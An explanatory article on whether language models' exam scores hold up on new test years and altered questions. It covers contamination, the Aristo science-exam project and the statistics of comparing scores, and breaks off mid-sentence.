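# Testing whether language models' exam scores hold up on unseen years and changed questions

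## What a score on a fixed exam can and cannot show

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and one common way to measure its ability is to give it an exam written for people. Researchers take questions from school science tests, university entrance papers and mathematics competitions, count the model's right answers, and compare the total with those of other models or human candidates. This was done before today's chatbots existed. From 2014 to 2019, the Aristo project worked on a program that could pass school science exams. Exams are convenient because the questions, answers and human results already exist. But a pupil's mark is meaningful largely because the pupil hasn't seen the paper beforehand. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, where past papers are easy to find, so a model may have already seen the questions.

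### Training and the cutoff date

Developers train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes a very large body of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. Nobody has to label this text by hand. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, this let companies scrape nearly anything they could find online, which left outsiders unable to know or control what a given model had trained on. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model further, for instance on example answers and graded attempts at tasks, to shape how it answers and reasons.

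Exam questions can enter the training data at either stage. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company trains its Claude models on public internet text, public and private datasets, some user data, and synthetic data that other models generated. The internet text could include a past paper from a school's website, and a private dataset could include a collection of practice questions. A model that writes synthetic exercises could also reproduce a question from its own training data.

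The *training cutoff* is the date after which a developer says no text entered the model's training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the cutoff as August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. An exam that pupils first took in November 2025 is therefore new to Sonnet 4.6 but may be in Fable 5's training data. A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, in which case post-training can still add later material. The date up to which a model has dependable knowledge can also differ from the date of its last training text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* specifications list the two separately, though both are January 2026 for that model.

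### Giving a model an exam

Whoever runs the test first turns each question into a *prompt*, the text given to the model. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early literacy, uses a typical prompt. It begins with the language the question is about and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D, followed by the question and its options. A second version has no options and calls for a short answer.

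The model then produces its response by sampling. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next. Some variation remains even with the randomness set to zero, because of how providers' servers process requests in batches. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several attempts at each question. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI systems.

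The meaning of a score depends on how the evaluator combines a model's repeated attempts at a question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 60% of attempts, each independent of the others. Its average score over many attempts is 60%. If the evaluator requires at least three correct answers in five attempts, the model passes about 68% of the time. If one correct answer in five is enough, it passes 99% of the time. All three scores are correct, so a model reported at 99% may have the same ability as one reported at 60%.

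Scores also depend on other test settings. A model generally does better when it writes out more reasoning before answering, but this costs more to run. A poorly written prompt can make a capable model look weak, so a low score may not reflect the model's ability either. An evaluator who leaves internet access on may unknowingly let the model look up answers.

Scoring comes in three main forms:

- **By option letter.** A program searches the response for the chosen letter. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, a second model reads the response when the program cannot find one.
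- **By final answer.** A program, or a second model where the wording can vary, compares the model's number or phrase with the answer key.
- **By human marker.** A person reads the working or the essay and awards marks, which is slow and expensive.

Choosing an option and producing an answer are different tasks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) states the difference formally. In a free-response exam, the model sees only the question and must generate one of its correct answers. In a multiple-choice exam, the model also sees one correct answer and several wrong ones, and only has to tell the correct one from the rest. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average.

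### Six terms, with a school to illustrate them

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and scoring, which researchers use to compare models. For example, a chemistry paper that every candidate takes unchanged, together with its mark scheme, would be a benchmark. Many exams recur, and a *test year* is one dated edition of an exam. The June 2024 and June 2025 chemistry papers are different test years.

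A *held-out set* consists of questions that developers keep out of training and development and use only to measure the finished model. Machine learning developed around this practice of training on one part of the data and testing on another. In practice, however, researchers post their test sets online for everyone to use, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay points out.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. Learning the subject does not count. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore distinguishes web pages that contain the question from those that contain only the fact behind the answer, and treats only the first kind as a problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that contamination is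 likely even when developers act in good faith.

*Overfitting to a benchmark* means improving on one benchmark without improving on new questions of the same kind, whatever the cause. For example, a class might drill on the 2020 to 2024 papers and raise its marks on those papers but not on the 2025 paper. Contamination is one cause, but overfitting can also happen more slowly. If researchers keep the training methods that raise the score on a popular benchmark and drop the others, their methods gradually fit that benchmark even if no test question enters the training data. An evaluator can cause a similar problem by trying dozens of prompts on the exam questions and reporting the best result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting scores on another.

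Finally, a *question variant* is an altered version of a question. For example, a train might leave at 9:10 instead of 8:40, the question might be reworded, or the right answer might move from C to A.

### Four explanations of a high score

Here is an invented question of the sort that appears in school science papers.

> Amira fills a glass bottle to the brim with water, screws the cap on tightly and leaves it in the freezer overnight. In the morning the glass has cracked. Why?
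>
> (A) The water shrank.
> (B) The glass melted.
> (C) The water expanded as it turned to ice and pushed the glass apart.
> (D) The water became heavier.

The answer is C. A model that picks it may have the *ability* the exam is meant to measure, which here means knowing that water expands when it freezes and applying that to a bottle. It may instead have *memory of this question* from a copy in its training data. The answer may also come from *training aimed at this type of question*, such as many thousands of four-option practice items in school science. Or the model may have used a *shortcut in the format*, since C is by far the longest option and the only one that describes a mechanism, and even a pupil who hadn't learned the material might well pick it.

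Each explanation makes different predictions about what happens to the score when somebody changes the exam.

| Source of the right answers | New test year | Question reworded | Options reordered | Options made alike, or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Memory of these questions | Falls | Falls if the memory is of exact words, holds if it is of the gist | Falls if the memory is of the letter | Holds if the memory is of the answer's content |
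| Training aimed at this type of question | Holds while the style of the exam stays the same | Mostly holds | Holds | Holds if they are alike, may fall if they are gone |
| Shortcut in the options | Holds if the new options contain the same clue | Holds | Holds | Falls |

The entries for memory depend on what the model retained. If it retained only "C", moving the right answer to A is enough to reveal that. If it retained "the water expanded", neither reordering the options nor gently rewording the question will lower its score. A better probe changes the question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, for example by asking whether the water from a melted block of ice takes up more or less room than the ice did. Next year's paper is an even cleaner test, provided that it really is new. It might ask why wet rock splits over a frosty winter, and remembering the question about Amira's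 bottle would not be enough to answer that unless the model could also apply the physics.

Testing a model on a new year's exam does little to expose shortcuts. If the same people write the next exam and again word the correct option more carefully than the wrong ones, picking the longest option will work as well as before. A researcher can catch this shortcut by rewriting the options (A might become "The water shrank as it turned to ice and pulled the glass inward") or by asking for a free answer. Another method is to hide the question and show only the options, but the results need careful interpretation because, as Balepur and colleagues point out, a model can succeed from the options alone in two ways. It can follow a shallow cue such as length, which is a defect in the exam. Or it can infer the question from the mentions of water, ice and glass and then answer it, which takes much of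 the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

Aimed training is hard to judge because it passes nearly every test in the table and isn't obviously cheating. Pupils who work through past papers learn some chemistry, and a model that can answer any school science question in the usual format has a real ability. But aimed training makes scores harder to compare. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay illustrates this with a choice between a worse student who prepared better for the exam and a better student who prepared less. Two models with equal scores may differ in this way, and the difference will matter when somebody uses them for anything other than the exam.

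Most real scores will reflect both memory and ability. If a model answers a share *m* of the questions on an old paper correctly from memory, and would get a share *a* of questions right without any memory of them, its score on the old paper is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*, provided the remembered questions are no harder or easier than the rest. Its score on an equally hard new paper is *a*, so the drop is *m*(1 − *a*). A model that remembers half the old paper and has an unaided score of 60% gets 80% on the old paper and loses 20 points on the new one. If its unaided score is 95%, it loses only 2.5 points. A small drop by a strong model therefore shows that any contamination made little difference to its score, but its training data may still have included questions from the old paper.

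A drop in score can also mislead, by making the original score look inflated when it was not. The new exam may be harder, the rewording may have made a question ambiguous, or the difference of a few points may be sampling error, the chance variation that comes from using a limited number of questions.

### New questions of the same kind, and other tasks

Suppose that a model gets 90% on one year's science paper, 90% on the next year's, and 89% when researchers reword every question and make the answer options similar. Memory and shortcuts are then poor explanations for its scores. The results show that the model can answer school science questions, including ones it has not seen before. People often also conclude that the model is good at science, at reasoning, or at thinking in general, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

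A fixed exam contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across all similar questions. The benchmark can be an unrepresentative sample of those questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so success on AIME problems would not predict success on the same problems with large, awkward numbers. Testing whether a score holds for "the same kind of question" therefore requires first defining which changes keep a question the same kind.

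No number of new exam papers can settle the claim about other tasks. A plumber may want to know why a pipe burst in January, or a teacher may want to find out what a confused pupil has misunderstood about ice. Both tasks draw on the fact behind Amira's bottle, but neither is set out in a tidy paragraph with one correct answer. Universities and employers accept people's exam marks partly because people who have the skills an exam tests tend to have others it leaves out. A program with the same marks may lack those other skills, especially if it was trained for the exam.

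Social scientists call a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning, a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it claims to measure. One check is whether several tests of the same construct agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this check to language models. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tests have different formats, since five multiple-choice mathematics exams could agree simply because the developer trained the model hard on multiple-choice mathematics.

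It is easy to confuse whether an exam score holds up on new questions with whether the model has general ability. A model can do well on an unseen test year without having general ability, and it can fail at a practical job without having memorised the exam. New test years, newly written exams, question variants, deliberate contamination and searches for signs of memorisation mainly help to show whether a score holds for questions of the same kind. Comparisons between exam scores and performance on other work provide evidence about general ability. The following sections cover these kinds of evidence in turn, starting with Aristo and the statistics needed to compare two exam scores.

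## The Aristo science-exam project, 2014 to 2019

New York State used to set one science exam for fourth-graders, who are about nine, and another for eighth-graders, who are about thirteen. AI researchers call both Regents exams. The Allen Institute for AI built a program called Aristo to pass them.

In 2014 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that such exams were a poor target. One of his objections in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a position paper whose current text is dated 2018, was that the fourth-grade exam he reviewed had very similar problems from one year to the next. If a team pooled ten years of exams, shuffled the questions and trained a program on half of them, some questions in the other half would closely resemble ones in the training half. The program could get those right without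 handling anything new, so Davis expected scores from pooled years to be unrealistically high.

Five years later, the Aristo team reported that its system had earned an A. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, described the results as "robust across different test years and different variations of this kind of test". They had run several checks to support this claim, some of which support it better than others.

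### How Aristo chose an answer

Aristo consisted of eight solver programs and a component that combined their confidence scores. Three solvers relied on search and word statistics. One searched a 280-gigabyte collection of web text for a sentence that shared words with both the question and an answer option. Another measured how much more often words from the question and the option occurred near each other than chance would predict. Three more solvers tried to reason from facts or sentences they retrieved. The last two used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and they dominated the final score.

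BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting words that have been hidden in a passage. Neither model writes answers the way a chatbot does, so the team *fine-tuned* them, or trained them further on one particular task, to score answer options. For each option, the model received up to ten retrieved sentences, the question and that option, and produced a score. The option with the highest score became the answer.

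The fine-tuning focused heavily on exams. It began with 87,866 multiple-choice questions on English comprehension from Chinese schools and continued with about 9,000 on science, including 665 from New York's Living Environment exam for older students.

### The scores

The team assigned each Regents paper as a whole to a training, development or test set. Neither the researchers nor the program saw the test sets during training. Aristo also took a broader test called ARC. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) introduced ARC as a set of 7,787 science questions for pupils in grades 3 to 9. Its Challenge portion contains only questions that a search method and a word co-occurrence method both got wrong.

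| Test set | Questions | Word co-occurrence alone | BERT solver | RoBERTa solver | Full Aristo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regents Grade 4 | 109 | 66.3% | 86.2% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| Regents Grade 8 | 119 | 69.1% | 86.6% | 88.2% | 91.6% |
| Regents Grade 12 | 632 | 47.0% | 75.5% | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 77.8% | 81.8% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | not applicable | 57.6% | 64.6% | 64.3% |

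The Grade 8 result amounts to 109 right answers out of 119. Three years earlier, the best system in a public contest on eighth-grade science scored 59.3%.

Davis had written that statistics over surface features could not solve the problems on standardized science tests, but a solver that used only word co-occurrence got 69% of these Grade 8 questions right. He underestimated what word statistics could do. His mistake rather helps his case against the exam, though, since it means a program can answer most of these questions using only which words tend to appear together.

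Aristo made the most errors on questions where that trick fails. It scored 87% on ARC Easy but 64% on ARC Challenge. Adding the older solvers to the RoBERTa solver raised the score by a few points on the easier questions but not on ARC Challenge.

### Three newer years, and what RoBERTa could have read

To check for overfitting, Clark and colleagues ran Aristo on the 2017, 2018 and 2019 exams for Grades 4 and 8, none of which were in the project's datasets. Aristo averaged 92.86% on Grade 4 and 93.33% on Grade 8. The *year gap*, a model's score on older test years minus its score on a newer one, was about −3 points for Grade 4 and −2 for Grade 8. Aristo did slightly better on the newer exams, whereas overfitting to the older ones should have made it do worse.

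The sample was small. The 2018 and 2019 Grade 8 papers together have about 40 questions of the kind Aristo could take, so three years would probably give about 60. With that many questions, the improvement over the benchmark score amounts to one more correct answer. The check also left out Grade 12, where Aristo was weaker.

A more serious problem is that the team controlled only its own datasets, and RoBERTa had already been trained on a large amount of web text that others had chosen. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) lists over 160 gigabytes of training text: books and Wikipedia, 63 million news articles, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a set of story-like pages. The news articles were crawled between September 2016 and February 2019. Pupils sat the June 2017 and June 2018 exams during that period, so a page discussing those questions could have entered the training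 text.

The June 2019 exam is the only one of the three that was almost certainly new to RoBERTa. Pupils sat it on 3 June, four months after the news crawl ended. Liu and colleagues give no end date for the other web text, but they published in July, which left less than two months for someone to post the questions and for RoBERTa to be trained on them. An average over all three years combines this exam with two that may not have been new to the model.

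New York State posts its past papers and scoring keys as PDF files, as the New York State Education Department's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* archive shows. The Reddit-linked collection kept only ordinary web pages, according to UCI's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021), a description in a University of California dataset archive. That filter would have excluded the official files, but questions from the earlier years could still have leaked into the collection if a revision site had copied them into a web page and Reddit users had linked to it.

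BERT's results are a better reason not to worry much about memorization. BERT was pretrained only on books and English Wikipedia, which are unlikely to contain a New York exam paper. Yet the BERT solver scored 86.6% on the Grade 8 benchmark, less than two points below the RoBERTa solver. RoBERTa's extra text therefore helped little there, whether through memory of the exam or a better command of English. On Grade 12 the difference was nearly seven points, and it is impossible to tell from these scores how much of that came from memory.

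BERT could still have seen answers in the sentences Aristo gave it from the project's own web collection. If that collection contained old exam questions with their answers, both language models would have benefited on the benchmark. But the team described the collection in 2016, before pupils sat any of the newer exams. Unless someone added to it later, it could not have contained those exams, and Aristo's score still held up on them.

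### Changing and isolating the answer options

The team's second kind of check altered the options and left the question alone. For each question, the researchers gathered about 100 right answers to *other* questions, had the RoBERTa solver rank them by how tempting it found them, and added the top four as extra wrong options. The solver's score dropped by more than 40 percentage points. As Clark and colleagues admit, this was unfair, because they had picked the options for their power to confuse that very model. They then trained it further on eight-option questions and tested it again. Across all the test sets its score went from 69.1% with four options to 59.5% with eight, a drop of about 10 points. (Both figures are for a single model with simplified retrieval, so they are lower than those in the table above.)

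Part of this drop comes from lower odds of guessing correctly rather than from confusion, because a guess among eight options succeeds half as often as a guess among four. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *n* options on the rest. Its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A score of 69.1% with four options implies that *k* is about 59%, and the same model would score 64% with eight. The lower odds therefore account for roughly half of the drop.

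The results are less uniform across grades than the average suggests. On Grade 8 the solver's score fell from 78.9% to 76.4%, slightly better than the 75.4% that the formula predicts. On Grade 12 it fell from 75.3% to 58.0%, when guessing alone would have lowered it only to 71%. The claim that the solver is robust to this change is therefore fair for Grade 8 but hard to defend for Grade 12. Some of the failures look odd to a human reader. Asked for the word for the condition of the air outdoors at a given time, the solver chose "weather" from four options but "gradient" from eight.

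To test whether the options gave away the answer, the researchers also trained a new RoBERTa model on the options alone, without the question or retrieved sentences. It scored 38% on Grade 8 and 48% on Grade 12, where chance is 25%. By the same guessing formula, the model could answer about 17% of the Grade 8 questions and 31% of the Grade 12 questions from the options. Such shortcuts alone cannot produce a score near 90%, though they may have contributed to it. Clark and colleagues attribute the low figures to the exam's professional authors, since paid crowd workers often reuse stock phrases when they write wrong answers. Researchers have since run far more thorough tests of the options on newer models.

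### How much of the exam Aristo took

Aristo could not read diagrams or write answers, so the team removed every question that needed either, which was most of the exam. Of the 85 questions in NYSED's *Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2019), 40 call for a written response and another 27 are multiple-choice questions with a diagram, photograph, graph or table. That leaves 18 questions, about a fifth of the exam.

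The omitted questions differ from the multiple-choice ones in what they test as well as in format. One sample question in Clark and colleagues' paper asks which equipment would best separate iron filings from black pepper, and the first option is a magnet. The 2019 exam asks pupils to describe the best way to separate small pieces of iron from sand and offers no options, so Aristo could not attempt it.

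Pupils also took a hands-on performance test, which counted towards the final mark according to NYSED's 2019 scoring chart. The state counts a final mark above 85% as meeting its standards with distinction. Clark and colleagues say Aristo reached this level if the same scale applies to the questions it took. There is little reason to think it does, because the state set the scale for pupils who took the whole exam.

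### Repetition after the checks

Davis was right about the repetition. NYSED's *Grade 4 Elementary-Level Science Test* (2012) has a question on which form of energy burning paper produces, and NYSED's *Grade 4 Elementary-Level Science Test* (2018) has the same question about clapping hands. The eighth-grade exam, which he did not examine, also repeats questions. NYSED's *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2012) includes one question on what may result from abnormal cell division and another on which organ system produces most of the hormones that regulate the body. Both return in 2019 with slightly different wording and the same answers, cancer and the endocrine system. So two of the 18 questions Aristo could take in 2019 were reworded from a single earlier paper. Another 2012 question, on where human fertilization and development take place, reappears almost unchanged in NYSED's *Grade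 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2018).

Keeping each exam whole does not solve this. If the 2012 paper is in the training set and the 2019 paper is not, the program is still trained on the question about cell division before the test. A new test year does not solve it either, because its writers draw on the same stock. New problems are therefore harder to obtain than new text, and today's mathematics competitions have some of the same trouble.

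Other question sets also contain repeats. *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions* (2024) lists a test question from ARC whose closest training question differed in only one answer option. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) reports that annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each of three general-knowledge datasets and found that between 27.5% and 33.6% had a duplicate in the training data.

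School science also covers a limited range of topics. *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams* (2019) sorted all of ARC's questions into only 406 topics, starting from the Regents syllabus. ARC's training set has 3,370 questions, or about eight per topic, so a new question will usually be on a topic that several of Aristo's training questions already covered.

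Whether the scores were "unrealistically high" depends on what they are used to predict. Aristo's 92% was a realistic forecast of its score on similar questions in the next June's Regents exam, since that exam would also repeat earlier material. It was a worse guide to Aristo's performance on school science in general. Aristo got about 80% on the whole ARC test set, which draws on exams from many states, though the lower score could come from harder questions as well as from less repetition.

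Davis had a larger objection that none of these checks could address. Exam authors leave out whatever every child already knows, because a question that everyone gets right is useless for ranking pupils. Davis wrote some of the missing questions himself, including whether you can make a watermelon fit into a sandwich bag by folding it, and how soon after its death a cow comes back to life. A program might fail these questions and still do well on the Regents exam, and testing it on another ten years of exams would not reveal the problem.

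## The statistics of comparing scores on two exams

Aristo did about two points better on the newer Grade 8 papers than on the older ones. But with only about 60 newer questions, luck in the choice of questions can move the difference by about eight points either way. The scores are therefore consistent with no overfitting, and also with a six-point drop in true accuracy. Comparing two exams is also difficult because one may be harder than the other, and because developers may have picked the model for doing well on the older one.

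### Sampling error and exam length

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of all questions of some kind correctly, and an exam contains *n* of those questions, drawn independently. The model's score will vary from one such exam to the next. The *standard error* measures how much:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. Since *p* is unknown, researchers use the observed score to estimate the standard error and report a 95% *confidence interval* around that score. The mathematics competition AIME has 30 problems a year. For a model that scores 80% on them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 points, and the interval is about ±14 points.

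The difference between a model's scores on two years' exams is even less certain, because both scores vary. Its standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which widens the interval to about ±20 points. A drop from 85% on one year's AIME to 70% on the next could therefore be due to chance.

| Questions in each exam | Margin on one score of 80% | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
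| 100 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 490 | ±3.5 points | ±5 points |
| 1,319 and 1,205 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

The last row uses the sizes of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and GSM1k, a matched test for it.

With 490 questions per exam, the margin of error is ±5 points, but a true five-point drop would be statistically significant only half the time, because chance is as likely to make the observed drop smaller as larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference with a chosen probability. By the same reasoning, researchers comparing scores of around 80% on two separate exams would need about 1,000 questions in each to detect a true five-point drop four times out of five. With 30 questions in each, they would detect a true ten-point drop only about one time in six.

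Even these margins are unreliable on short exams. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated exams of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. At 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 30 out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older method designed for proportions. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% for a score of 30 out of 30, and from 63% to 90% for 24 out of 30.

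Only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks included any statistical test, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

### Asking the same question four times

Writing a good exam question takes more work than running a model again, so evaluators often collect several answers to each question, although this helps less than it may seem to.

A model's score varies for two reasons. Some questions are easier for it than others, so the score depends on which ones the exam happens to contain. The model also answers the same question differently on different attempts. If *V*q is the variance of the model's chance of success across questions, *V*a is the average variance of its answers to a single question, and the model answers each question *K* times, the variance of its score is

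(*V*q + *V*a/*K*)/*n*

Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the second term. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so *V*q is 1/12 and *V*a is 1/6. Collecting four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance, but collecting more can't reduce it below a third of its original value.

Making the model deterministic doesn't solve the problem either. Miller considers true/false questions with the same even spread, and a model that always gives its more probable answer. Its answer to each question is then always right or always wrong, so *V*a falls to zero. But *V*q triples to 1/4, so the total is the same as for one ordinary answer per question.

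*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on new mathematics competitions, takes four answers per problem and calculates the variance as *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of answers. At 80% on 30 problems, *N* is 120 and the margin is ±7 points, instead of ±14 with one answer per problem. That would be right if the model had an 80% chance on every problem. But if it solves the same 24 problems every time and fails the same six, the extra answers add no information and the margin is still ±14. In Miller's example, which lies between these extremes, the formula gives half the correct variance and an interval about 30% too narrow.

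Balunovic and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 55% ± 10.9 on 20 programming-based problems from the website Project Euler. That is the margin for 80 independent answers, four per problem. But if GPT-5 solved the same 11 problems on each attempt, the margin for its score on problems of this kind would be about ±22.

Whether luck in the choice of questions matters depends on the purpose of the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published, where the aim is to know those particular questions. For that purpose only *V*a matters, and the MathArena formula overstates the uncertainty. Balunovic and colleagues defend their method by drawing 100 answers to each problem and showing that averages of four stay close together. This is good evidence that four answers per problem are enough to estimate a model's score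 on those problems closely, but it cannot show how the score would change with different problems, which is what matters for a year gap.

### Pairs, clusters and question effects

Researchers can compare two scores with much less uncertainty when both come from the same questions. Wang imagines a model that gets 50% on this year's exam and another that got 60% on last year's. The second model may have had easier questions. If both had taken the same exam, the ten-point difference would be stronger evidence that the second model is better, because the exam's difficulty would have affected both.

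A *paired test* looks at the difference between two models' scores on each question. The variance of the difference between scores *A* and *B* is Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*), and the covariance is large when the models tend to get the same questions right. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models need to differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing the problems and averaging over many answers per problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

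Pairing also works when one model answers both the original questions and their variants. Suppose a model gets 82 of 100 original questions right and 74 of their variants, with nine questions right only in the original form and one right only in the altered form. If we treat the two sets as separate exams, the gap is 8 ± 11 points, which could easily be luck. The paired calculation gives 8 ± 6, because 90 of the 100 questions had the same result both times. Two test years contain different questions, so their results cannot be paired, and measuring a year gap as precisely takes much longer exams.

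Questions on one exam can also be related to each other, for instance when several of them concern the same reading passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. *Clustered standard errors* allow for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group, which is positive when the model tends to do well or badly on both. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three tests:

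| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Accounting for groups of related questions triples DROP's standard error, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Four answers to the same problem also form a group, so clustering by problem would correct the MathArena formula. However, clustering needs a reasonable number of groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were also unreliable on small exams.

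A *mixed model* handles the same problem by estimating how hard each question is. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used one to re-analyse GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 arithmetic problems and 50 variants of each. If *P* is the chance of a right answer, their basic equation is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × *variant* + *u*

Here *variant* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one, so *b* measures the effect of the alteration. The *random effect* *u* has one value for each original problem and its 50 variants, to allow for some problems being easier than others. The 5,000 variants therefore don't count as unrelated questions. To estimate the uncertainty in *b*, Długosz and colleagues refitted the equation 2,000 times on random selections of problems, keeping each problem's variants together. In this analysis, 8 of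 the 20 models they tested had a significant change in accuracy.

The equation can include other terms, such as one for the size of the numbers in a problem. But replacing *variant* with the exam year would not show whether a model had overfitted, because *b* would then combine any effect of memory with any difference in difficulty between the two exams.

### Papers of unequal difficulty

Longer exams reduce sampling error, but they do nothing about a paper that is harder than the last one. *Item response theory*, a family of models from educational testing, shows how much difference this can make. In its simplest version, a candidate of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

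*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *d*))

A candidate has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when their ability equals its difficulty. Suppose every question on the new paper is harder by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. A candidate who got 80% on the old paper will get about 71% on the new one, though their ability hasn't changed. A 50% candidate will drop to 38%, and a 95% candidate to 92%. A nine-point gap between years therefore can't show on its own that a model remembered the old questions. A larger gap for a weaker model doesn't show that it remembered more, either, because the same change in difficulty lowers scores most in the middle of the range.

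Exam boards correct for difficulty by *equating* their papers. One way is to put some of the same questions, called *anchor questions*, in both years' papers and keep them secret in between. If this year's pupils average six points lower than last year's but do equally well on the anchors, the new paper is probably about six points harder. If they also do six points worse on the anchors, the pupils are probably weaker and the papers about equally hard. Item response theory makes the same comparison question by question. It estimates every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty from the answers, and the anchors put both years on one scale.

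This is rarely possible with the exams used to test language models. Competitions such as AIME publish all their problems and write new ones each year, so they have no secret anchors. New York repeated some questions in its science exams, but those questions were already public, so a model could have been trained on them.

Researchers can still use the published results of human candidates. Balunovic and colleagues assume that people at the same percentile are about equally able each year, so any change in their scores reflects the difficulty of the paper. Here are some invented results:

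| Human percentile | Score on older paper | Score on newer paper |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 68% | 60% |
| 95th | 76% | 70% |
| 99th | 87% | 83% |

Suppose a model gets 88% on the older exam and 70% on the newer one, which came out after its training. A score of 70% is at the 95th percentile of people who took the newer exam. The 95th percentile on the older exam was 76%, so that is the model's expected score there. By this method, six points of the 18-point gap between the model's scores are due to the newer exam being harder, and the other 12 may come from contamination.

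If each exam has 30 problems, the margin of error on the difference in scores is about ±20 points, so an excess of 12 points is within sampling error. Testing 20 models would not give 20 independent pieces of evidence, because if the older exam happened to contain problems that suit language models, all of them would score above the human line together.

The method fails when people and models find different questions hard. For example, the older paper might have many long but routine counting problems, while the newer one has short problems that depend on a diagram. People working under a time limit might do equally badly on both. A model with no time limit but a poor grasp of diagrams would do much better on the older paper, and the method would count this as a sign of contamination. A change in who enters the competition can also distort the result. If the newer paper attracted many weaker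 candidates, a given score on it would correspond to a higher percentile. The method would then predict too high a score for the model on the older paper and could miss real contamination.

Comparing models with human test-takers also becomes imprecise near the top of the score range, because few people score that high and one problem on a 15-problem AIME paper is worth nearly seven percentage points. Balunovic and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 outscored the top 1% of people on AIME and on HMMT, another American competition.

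Models released before either paper are another possible reference group, since they are more likely to have difficulty with the same things as the model under suspicion. If an older model's score drops ten points between the papers and the suspected model's drops 18, a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the extra eight points. But the older models must score high enough for a change to show. On HMMT 2025, for example, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%.

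### Reusing the same test

Even without contamination, overfitting can be large on a short exam. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on a 30-question exam, and each version has a true accuracy of 80% and makes independent errors. On average, the best version will score about 92%. If the developer releases that version, it will probably score about 80% on the next year's exam, a year gap of 12 points.

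Statisticians can allow for this if the developer settles on all the versions before scoring any of them. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that one model's score on *n* questions differs from its true accuracy by more than *ε*. The chance that this happens to at least one of *k* models cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the *union bound*. Together they give

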